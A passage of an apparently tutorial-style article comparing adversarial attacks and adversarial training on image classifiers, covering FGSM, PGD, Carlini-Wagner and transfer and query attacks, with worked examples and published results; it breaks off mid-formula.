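# Adversarial training and adversarial attacks: their objectives, their place in the pipeline and their uses

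## What an attack does and what adversarial training does

An adversarial attack searches for an input that makes a trained machine-learning model err, without changing the model. Adversarial training is a way to produce a model on which that search mostly fails. During training, the developer repeatedly runs an attack against the partly trained model and adjusts the model to answer correctly on the inputs the attack finds. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, a field that started with spam filters, grew fast once researchers found that imperceptible changes to a photograph could fool image-recognition networks, and now covers language models too.

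An attack produces inputs, while adversarial training produces a model, and most of the practical differences between them follow from that. People often confuse the two because they share formulas, software and most of their vocabulary.

### The model and its two gradients

Most of the basic research uses image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "pig" or "airliner". A neural network computes this function using many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. It is near zero when the network gives almost all its probability to $y$, and large when the network gives almost all of it to another label.

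Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. The training algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one slope per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step against its slope and repeats.

The loss also depends on the image $x$, so it has a second gradient, $\nabla_x L$, with one slope per pixel. The same software routine computes both gradients. Training uses $\nabla_\theta L$ to adjust $\theta$ so that the loss falls. An attacker who can compute $\nabla_x L$ uses it to change the image so that the loss rises and the network does worse on it.

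*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a model's life into a training stage, in which an algorithm finds the parameters, and a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions on new, unlabelled data. Developers usually test the model between the two. The parameters are fixed during testing, as they are in deployment, but the developer knows the correct labels and can count mistakes.

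### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The NIST glossary similarly defines it as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model at deployment time. Read literally, this excludes the attacked inputs used in a training loop, which are modified training samples. Vassilev and colleagues also call those adversarial examples when describing adversarial training, so the wider definition is preferable.

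*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives a more formal definition. Given a natural input $x$ and a distance measure $D$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. This definition works only if a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows. A pig with slightly shifted pixel values is still a pig, so the old label $y$ still applies and any other answer is an error.

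Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack counts as a success only if the model classified the original $x$ correctly. Without that requirement, an attack that changes nothing succeeds 10% of the time against a model that is right on 90% of unaltered images.

An attacker has to search for the alteration, because random damage is much less effective. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes found by search and averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

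### The two problems side by side

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, derive both procedures from the same loss. The attacker treats $\theta$ as fixed and looks for a change $\delta$, from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes, that raises the loss as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

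The developer who does adversarial training looks for parameters that keep this worst loss low on average over the data:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The bracketed part of the second formula is the first formula, called the *inner maximisation*, the search for the worst input. The part outside the brackets is the *outer minimisation*, the search for parameters that do well on that input. Removing the "max" leaves ordinary training. Replacing it with an average over random changes gives data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of images.

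Many developers train on both attacked and unaltered inputs. They minimise a *combined loss*, a weighted sum of the adversarial loss (on attacked inputs) and the clean loss (on unaltered ones).

| | Adversarial attack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The input | The parameters, with a fresh search over inputs at each step |
| What stays fixed | The parameters | The correct labels and the set of permitted changes |
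| Objective | Raise the loss on an input as far as the permitted changes allow | Lower the average loss that such an attack can reach |
| Stage | After training, in testing or deployment | During training, or in further training of an existing model |
| Who runs it | An outsider, or a developer or auditor playing that part | The developer, since it requires changing the parameters |
| What comes out | Altered inputs, and a count of how many worked | A new set of parameters |
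| What it is for | Causing errors, or measuring how easily someone could | Making such errors harder to cause |

An attacker can also choose a wrong label and search for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues did. This gives a second measure of robustness, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, whereas the formula above gives the worst loss within a fixed distance. Adversarial training generally uses the fixed-distance version because the inner maximisation needs a definite set to search.

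### One algorithm, used twice

A project usually uses the same attack algorithm twice, first in the training loop and then to test the finished model. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD) for both on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. PGD takes many small gradient steps and brings the result back inside the permitted set after each one. Their training attack took 7 steps per image, and their hardest test used 20 steps with otherwise the same settings.

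In training, the algorithm uses each attacked image for one parameter update, then discards it and attacks the updated model. In testing, the parameters stay fixed while the tester measures the model's performance. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

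Neither use solves the maximisation exactly. Carlini and colleagues point out that the true worst case is usually intractable to compute, so people approximate it with the attacks they have. An attack can therefore reveal that a model is weak, but its failure doesn't show that the model is strong, because a better search might have succeeded. Training has the same limitation, since the developer lowers the loss on the inputs that one algorithm found and has to hope that the model also improves on the inputs the algorithm missed.

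The attacks in this section start from a trained model. Poisoning attacks, which appear in the same taxonomies, interfere with the training stage, typically by planting malicious examples in the training data. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) also uses the word "adversarial", but its adversary is a second network that tries to tell real data from the first network's output. The goal of this setup is to produce realistic synthetic data, and there is no classifier to protect.

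### The threat model

The set $\mathcal{S}$ in both formulas has to be chosen as part of the *threat model*, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner or flip bits in the network's weights, and no amount of training on altered images would help.

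#### What the attacker may change

For images the usual choice is a ball around the original, meaning all changes up to a certain size $\epsilon$. There are two common ways to measure size:

- The $L_\infty$ ball limits the largest change to any one value: $\max_i |\delta_i| \leq \epsilon$. The attacker may alter every pixel at once, but none of them by more than $\epsilon$.
- The $L_2$ ball limits the total, as ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \leq \epsilon$. The attacker has one budget and can spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

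The same numerical limit allows very different changes under the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, an attacker who changes every pixel by the full amount moves the image a straight-line distance of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, far outside an $L_2$ ball of radius 1.5. But that $L_2$ limit lets the attacker turn two pixels from black to white (a distance of about 1.41), which the $L_\infty$ limit forbids. Neither ball contains the other, so a model that withstands one kind of attack won't necessarily withstand the other.

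The most common limit in work on colour images is an $L_\infty$ ball with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Mądry and colleagues' $\epsilon$ of 8 for CIFAR-10 is on that scale. On a scale from 0 to 1 it becomes 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. An attack can therefore change a pixel's red value from 120 to anything between 112 and 128, and can shift its green and blue values by up to 8 as well. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, each with up to 17 options, so the number of permitted images can have about 3,780 digits. That is too many to check one by one, which is why the attacks use gradients.

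The image format suggests a lower limit for $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that 8-bit storage discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes. The upper limit comes from the assumption that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle. No classifier could label that correctly, so high reported accuracy at such an $\epsilon$ is a sign that the attack was too weak. Choosing a value between these limits is a matter of judgement, and an $\epsilon$ that suits photographs may make no sense for other data.

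Balls of this kind poorly describe what real attackers do. Someone disguising malware can change as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation, and a crop can easily change pixels by far more than 8/255.

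Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-based threat model is highly limited but still defend it. They say that robustness inside a small ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This seems to justify using the balls as a test. It is a weaker reason to train on them, since the developer then spends resources protecting against changes that an attacker may never make.

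#### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker can see everything about the model, including its parameters, and so can compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in each label, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. *Grey-box* cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters.

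Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, points out that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that its input features are pixels. The attacker can then attempt a *transfer attack*, which involves collecting similar pictures, training a substitute model, attacking that model with full access, and trying the results on the real target.

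Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attackers, even where no real attacker would have such access to the model. This is partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues still allow a defender to keep a value secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can recover it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction meet these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

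The other reason is that a model that withstands a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of it, also withstands one with less knowledge, but not the reverse. In practice, this inference is only as reliable as the white-box attack is strong. The statement should also include the attacker's computing power. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists the required computational effort alongside knowledge and permitted changes, so the 7-step and 20-step attacks in the CIFAR-10 example count as two different attackers.

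#### What the attacker wants

In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where $C$ is the classifier, an *untargeted* attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if it causes a wrong answer chosen in advance, $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. Typically, an untargeted attack raises the loss for $y$, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for $y^*$. Often only one direction of error matters. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake.

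The word "targeted" can have a different meaning in older papers. Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on particular inputs or users, and call an attack that seeks a particular wrong label "error-specific".

Any test result must be reported with the perturbation set, the attacker's knowledge and goal, and the attack used, because a robust accuracy of 50% describes a model only under those conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing attack success rates across threat models or objectives, since they measure different risks.

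### From 2013 to 2017

Researchers had tricked linear spam filters with a few well-chosen word changes as early as 2004, so Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with deep learning. Present-day adversarial training, however, grew out of work from around 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, a group led by Biggio used gradient-based optimisation to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term and found that many of these inputs also fooled other networks. They also mixed them into training, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits rather than security, and cut a small network's test error on MNIST to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights. Their attack was too slow for wide use, so in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of size $\epsilon$ along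 the sign of the input gradient, which made it practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. In 2015 two groups, led by Ruitong Huang and Uri Shaham, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem but still used one-step attacks to solve the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues kept this formulation in 2017 but used the multi-step PGD attack to solve the inner problem.

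## Running an attack on a trained model

An attacker facing a fixed model needs an objective and a procedure for optimising it. The attacker wants to make the model err, but can't use gradients to optimise the error directly. The error is 0 wherever the model is right and 1 wherever it is wrong, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to change the input. Attackers therefore optimise a smoother quantity that should rise as the input gets closer to causing an error.

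### What the attacker optimises

A typical classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each of $K$ labels and returns the label with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and the logarithm is natural. Most attacks use one of four objectives built from these numbers.

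| Objective | Formula | When attackers choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the true label's loss | $\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, -\log p_y(x+\delta)$ | Any error will do, and the size limit is fixed |
| Lower a target label's loss | $\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, -\log p_t(x+\delta)$ | Only one particular wrong answer is useful |
| Raise the margin of the best wrong label | $\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \, \big[\max_{k \neq y} z_k(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$ | Cross-entropy is a poor guide to errors |
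| Find the smallest change | $\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|$ such that $C(x+\delta) = t$, or $\neq y$ | The question is how far each input lies from an error |

The default is to raise the true label's loss, because the developer's code already computes it. A targeted attack suits someone who needs one particular output, such as the fraudster in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019), who wants a credit model to return "highly credible". Targeted attacks are harder because they require larger changes to the input. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Causing any error took an average $L_2$ change of 0.32, while reaching a randomly chosen label took 0.96 and reaching the model's least likely label took 2.22.

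Unlike the losses, the margin has a direct meaning, since it is positive exactly when some wrong label outscores the right one. The 2013 attack by Biggio's group already used the two-label version of the margin. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the classifier computed a score $g(x)$ that was positive for the digit 3 and negative for anything else, and the attack lowered $g$ while keeping the change to the image small.

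### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Its weights are $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, its offset $b$ is 0, and it predicts $+1$ when the score $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. This is logistic regression, and its cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$, where $y$ is the label. The input $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$ has the label $+1$. Its score is $1.0 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0$, so the model classifies it correctly, with a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.313$.

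Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon = 0.3$. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every input by the full amount:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The gradient is $(-0.538, 0.269, -0.134)$, so the signs are $(-1, +1, -1)$ and the attacked input is $x' = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$. The new score is $0.4 - 0.5 + 0.05 = -0.05$. The loss rises to $\log(1 + e^{0.05}) = 0.718$, and the model now predicts $-1$.

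No permitted change lowers the score more. Each input contributes to the score separately, so the best attack moves each one as far as possible in its harmful direction, which lowers the score by $\epsilon (|2| + |{-1}| + |0.5|) = 3.5\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression for this reason. Setting $3.5\epsilon$ equal to the original score of 1 gives the smallest $\epsilon$ that reaches the boundary between the two answers, $1/3.5 \approx 0.286$. Of the eight ways to move all three inputs by exactly 0.3, only the one above changes the answer. The next most harmful leaves the score at 0.25.

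For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient of the loss for the target label $t$: $x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$. With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted attacks produce the same input.

#### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues use the same sum to explain why such small changes matter for an image. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed, so many changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the output. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal magnitude and the noise moves each pixel up or down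 by $\epsilon$ at random, the typical shift is only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 28 times smaller than the attacker's shift for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components such as rectified linear units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

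Their main evidence was how well the one-step attack worked. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM caused an error rate of 99.9% on a softmax classifier (a single linear layer followed by softmax) and 89.4% on a maxout network, a deeper model. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people could still read the digits.

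The success of FGSM shows that a linear approximation is often good enough to attack with, but it doesn't show that linearity causes the vulnerability. Other experiments partly support this explanation. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly along it, with correlations above 0.9. However, Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image, and larger changes agreed less with that gradient overall.

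The limits of a single step are clearer in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner searched for any $\epsilon$ at which FGSM would produce a randomly chosen label, and found one for only 2% of images. Taking many small sign steps, with the gradient recomputed at each, raised the success rate to 99%.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A one-dimensional example shows how a single step can fail. Let the attacker choose a change $d$ between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, and let the loss be $-(d - 0.1)^2$ (adding a constant would make it positive without affecting the search). At $d = 0$ the loss is $-0.01$ and the slope is positive, so FGSM moves the full distance to $d = 0.3$. This overshoots the peak, and the loss falls to $-0.04$, lower than at the start. PGD with steps of 0.05 moves to 0.05 and then to 0.1, where the slope is zero and the loss is at its highest.

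For an image and an $L_\infty$ limit, PGD works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point $x^{(0)}$ inside the permitted set, by shifting each pixel by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set. Any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value, and any pixel outside the valid range returns to that range.
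4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points if the budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

In a formula, where $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection onto the permitted inputs around $x$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}} \Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big) \Big).$$

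Suppose a pixel has value 120, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step moves it to 127. The second moves it to 129, which the projection reduces to 128, and it stays there. Under an $L_2$ limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and projects by shrinking the whole change down to length $\epsilon$ whenever it is longer.

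The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2, which can change a pixel's value by up to 14 within a permitted range 16 wide. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01, which can change it by up to 0.4 within a range 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts near one end of the range cannot reach the other, so the result partly depends on the starting point, which is one reason to restart the attack from a different point.

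A model without defences rarely calls for such care. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained normally, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM alone at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The extra work starts to matter on adversarially trained models. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had these accuracies at the same $\epsilon$:

| Attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network | Accuracy under attack |
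|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. An evaluation with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

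#### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD was missing inputs with much higher loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at clearly different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

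The conjecture looks too optimistic about PGD with a fixed step size. In the one-dimensional example, a run that starts at 0.07 alternates between 0.12 and 0.07 forever, because a step of 0.05 is too long to land on the peak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a similar problem on real networks, including Mądry and colleagues' own. They ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven step sizes, from $2\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/100$, and each time the loss levelled off below what a more flexible search reached.

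Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point it has found. Using cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 models, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best single PGD variant and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Keeping Auto-PGD but replacing cross-entropy with the margin lowered the figure to 49.46%, so on these models the choice of objective mattered several times more than the choice of step size.

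### Why cross-entropy can be a poor guide

Cross-entropy and the margin are more closely related than they look. *Soft margin* is the name that *MMA Training* (2018) gives to a smoothed version of the margin, which pools all the wrong labels where the ordinary margin uses only the strongest one:

$$r = \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k} - z_y.$$

The cross-entropy is then $-\log p_y = \log(1 + e^r)$. It always rises with $r$, so an attacker who maximises one also maximises the other. The pooling and the outer logarithm each cause a problem.

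Pooling can lead the search to the wrong input. In an example by Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, the attacker can reach only two outcomes. With ten labels, the first listed being correct, the probabilities might be

- $A = (0.11, 0.09, 0.10, \dots, 0.10)$, with a loss of $-\log 0.11 = 2.21$, or
- $B = (0.49, 0.51, 0, \dots, 0)$, with a loss of $-\log 0.49 = 0.71$.

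An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks $A$, but the model still answers correctly there because the correct class has the largest probability, 0.11. The attack therefore fails even though it has solved its optimisation problem, and it misses the real adversarial example, $B$.

Robey and colleagues add that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the answer remains correct, but this holds only as the number of labels grows. With ten labels, a loss below $\log 2 = 0.69$ guarantees a correct answer and a loss above $\log 10 = 2.30$ guarantees an error, so the loss can mislead the attacker only between those values. This range disappears with two labels and extends up to 6.9 with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet.

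To fix this, they maximise $z_k - z_y$ separately for each wrong label $k$ and keep the best result. They prove that, if each search finds its true maximum, the best margin is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists. In practice the searches are approximate, but on nine strong CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of this attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a widely used and much longer combination of attacks. However, the attack needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

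The outer logarithm creates a numerical problem. The slope of $\log(1 + e^r)$ with respect to $r$ is $1 - p_y$, which is close to zero when the model is confident. A small gradient doesn't hinder FGSM or PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit, because both use only its sign. But if $p_y$ is close enough to 1, the gradient rounds to exactly zero in limited-precision arithmetic, so it has no sign and the attack stops changing the input.

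A developer can make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model any more robust. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the model's answers unchanged but pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, had roughly this effect. It trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, then drops the division when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time against distilled networks, but an attack on the logits themselves succeeded every time. This is called *gradient masking*: the model's gradients stop guiding attacks although adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein later found the same problem in another CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing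 the logits by a constant before running PGD made the attack work.

The margin avoids the outer logarithm, though extreme rescaling could in principle still cause trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = - \frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. With Auto-PGD it brought the average robust accuracy down to 48.53%, slightly below the plain margin's 49.46%. On individual models the plain margin did up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better.

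Cross-entropy is still useful. Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps on a margin loss reduced it to 46.8%. The margin loss's gradient can also jump, because the strongest wrong label can change from one step to the next. *MMA Training* found the margin loss unstable for training for this reason and went back to cross-entropy. An attacker with enough compute should try both losses.

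### Finding the smallest change

The attacks so far fix $\epsilon$. Other attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error. In the three-input example, the smallest $L_\infty$ change is 0.286. The smallest $L_2$ change is the straight-line distance to the boundary, $1/\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.436$. To achieve it, the attacker mostly changes the first input, which has the largest weight. Changing all three inputs by 0.286 also reaches the boundary, but that change has an $L_2$ size of 0.495.

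For a neural network there is no such formula, and the requirement $C(x + \delta) = t$ is too irregular for gradient methods. Szegedy and colleagues had replaced it with a penalty, minimising a weighted sum of the squared distance and the target's cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but looked for a better penalty. Their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big( \max_{k \neq t} z_k(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta), \; -\kappa \Big).$$

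The second term falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the term stops falling, and the optimiser can reduce the objective further only by shrinking the change to the input. Setting $\kappa = 0$ favours an input just across the decision boundary, while a larger $\kappa$ favours one that the model misclassifies more confidently.

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the optimiser gives to making the attack succeed relative to keeping the change small. The attack fails if $c$ is too low, because the optimiser barely alters the image, while too high a value leads to a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each.

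"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven penalties on MNIST and calls cross-entropy the worst, but its results only partly support that ranking. With random targets, cross-entropy succeeded every time, though it needed an average $L_2$ change of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit margin. Three penalties built from plain probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of attempts. The paper's explanation for the trouble with cross-entropy is that no single penalty weight $c$ suits the whole search. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to get the search moving was far too large by the end.

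The attack must produce a valid image. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attack searches over an unrestricted variable $v$ and sets each pixel to $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(v) + 1)$, which always lies in that range. Stored images also allow only 256 levels per pixel, and rounding to them can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner round the pixel values and, if the attack then fails, adjust one pixel at a time until it works again.

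The $L_0$ and $L_2$ versions found changes 2 to 10 times smaller than the best earlier attacks, and no attack took more than a few minutes per image. They were still typically 10 to 100 times slower than the earlier $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ methods, which is a serious drawback inside a training loop. However, they provide more information because they give a distance for every image. The share of images with distances above any given $\epsilon$ estimates robust accuracy at that $\epsilon$, so one run covers every limit. As with any attack, the estimate tends to be too high.

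### Transfer attacks

All the attacks above require the target's gradients. An attacker without them can try a transfer attack from a substitute model. If the target answers queries, the attacker can use its answers as labels to train the substitute. Xu and colleagues describe a related method for an attacker who has full access temporarily. The attacker trains a generator network to produce adversarial examples, then keeps using it after losing access to the target.

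Goodfellow and colleagues offered their linear explanation partly to account for transfer, since models trained on similar data may learn similar weights. How well it works depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD from three sources:

| Where the attacker computed the change | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
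| On a copy of the network trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |
| On a separately trained copy of the network | 64.2% |
| On the target itself | 50.0% |

Attacks crafted on an ordinary network had almost no effect on an adversarially trained one. Attacks crafted on a separately trained copy of the target had more than half the effect of the white-box attack.

A transfer attack should never beat the best white-box attack, because an attacker with full access could use the same altered images. If one does, the white-box search was weak. In an early example from Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM run directly on their adversarially trained MNIST network caused an error rate of 17.9%, but images computed on the ordinary network caused 19.6% when transferred to the adversarially trained one.

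The best objective for a direct attack can work poorly in a transfer attack, because an input just across the substitute model's boundary may not cross the target model's. On Mądry and colleagues' network, margin-based perturbations computed on a separately trained copy left 78.7% accuracy, against 64.2% for cross-entropy PGD, although the two attacks were about equally strong when run directly on the network. Carlini and Wagner's $\kappa$ helps because requiring a larger lead on the substitute allows for differences between the models. Cross-entropy has the same weakness in targeted attacks. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) explains that its gradient fades once the target label is well ahead, so the margin stops growing, and proposes to keep increasing the margin.

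### Attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient by experiment. In the three-input example, raising the first input by 0.01 changes the score from 1.00 to 1.02, so the slope is 2. With one query at the original values and one with each input raised in turn, the attacker can recover all the weights and then run FGSM as before.

Estimating gradients this way takes many queries for images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries and 20 steps of PGD take more than 61,000. Random search usually needs fewer. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error. Croce and Hein run it with a budget of 5,000 queries per image. Because it never uses a gradient, it also works on models whose gradients have vanished, so testers include it even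 when they have full access to the model.

An attacker who sees only the final label has less information. In the example, changing one input by 0.01 never changes the label, so the attacker learns nothing from such queries. Label-only attacks usually start with an input the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, while checking that the model still gets it wrong.

### One change that must fool several models

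An attacker may want a single change to an input that works on several models, for instance because they don't know which one is in use. The simple approach is to lower the average attack loss over all the models. This tends to succeed fully on the models that are easy to attack and fail on the hard ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, instead concentrate on whichever model is resisting most. Let $F_i(\delta)$ be a loss that is high while model $i$ still answers correctly, and let $q_1, \dots, q_K$ be non-negative weights that add up to 1. The attack solves

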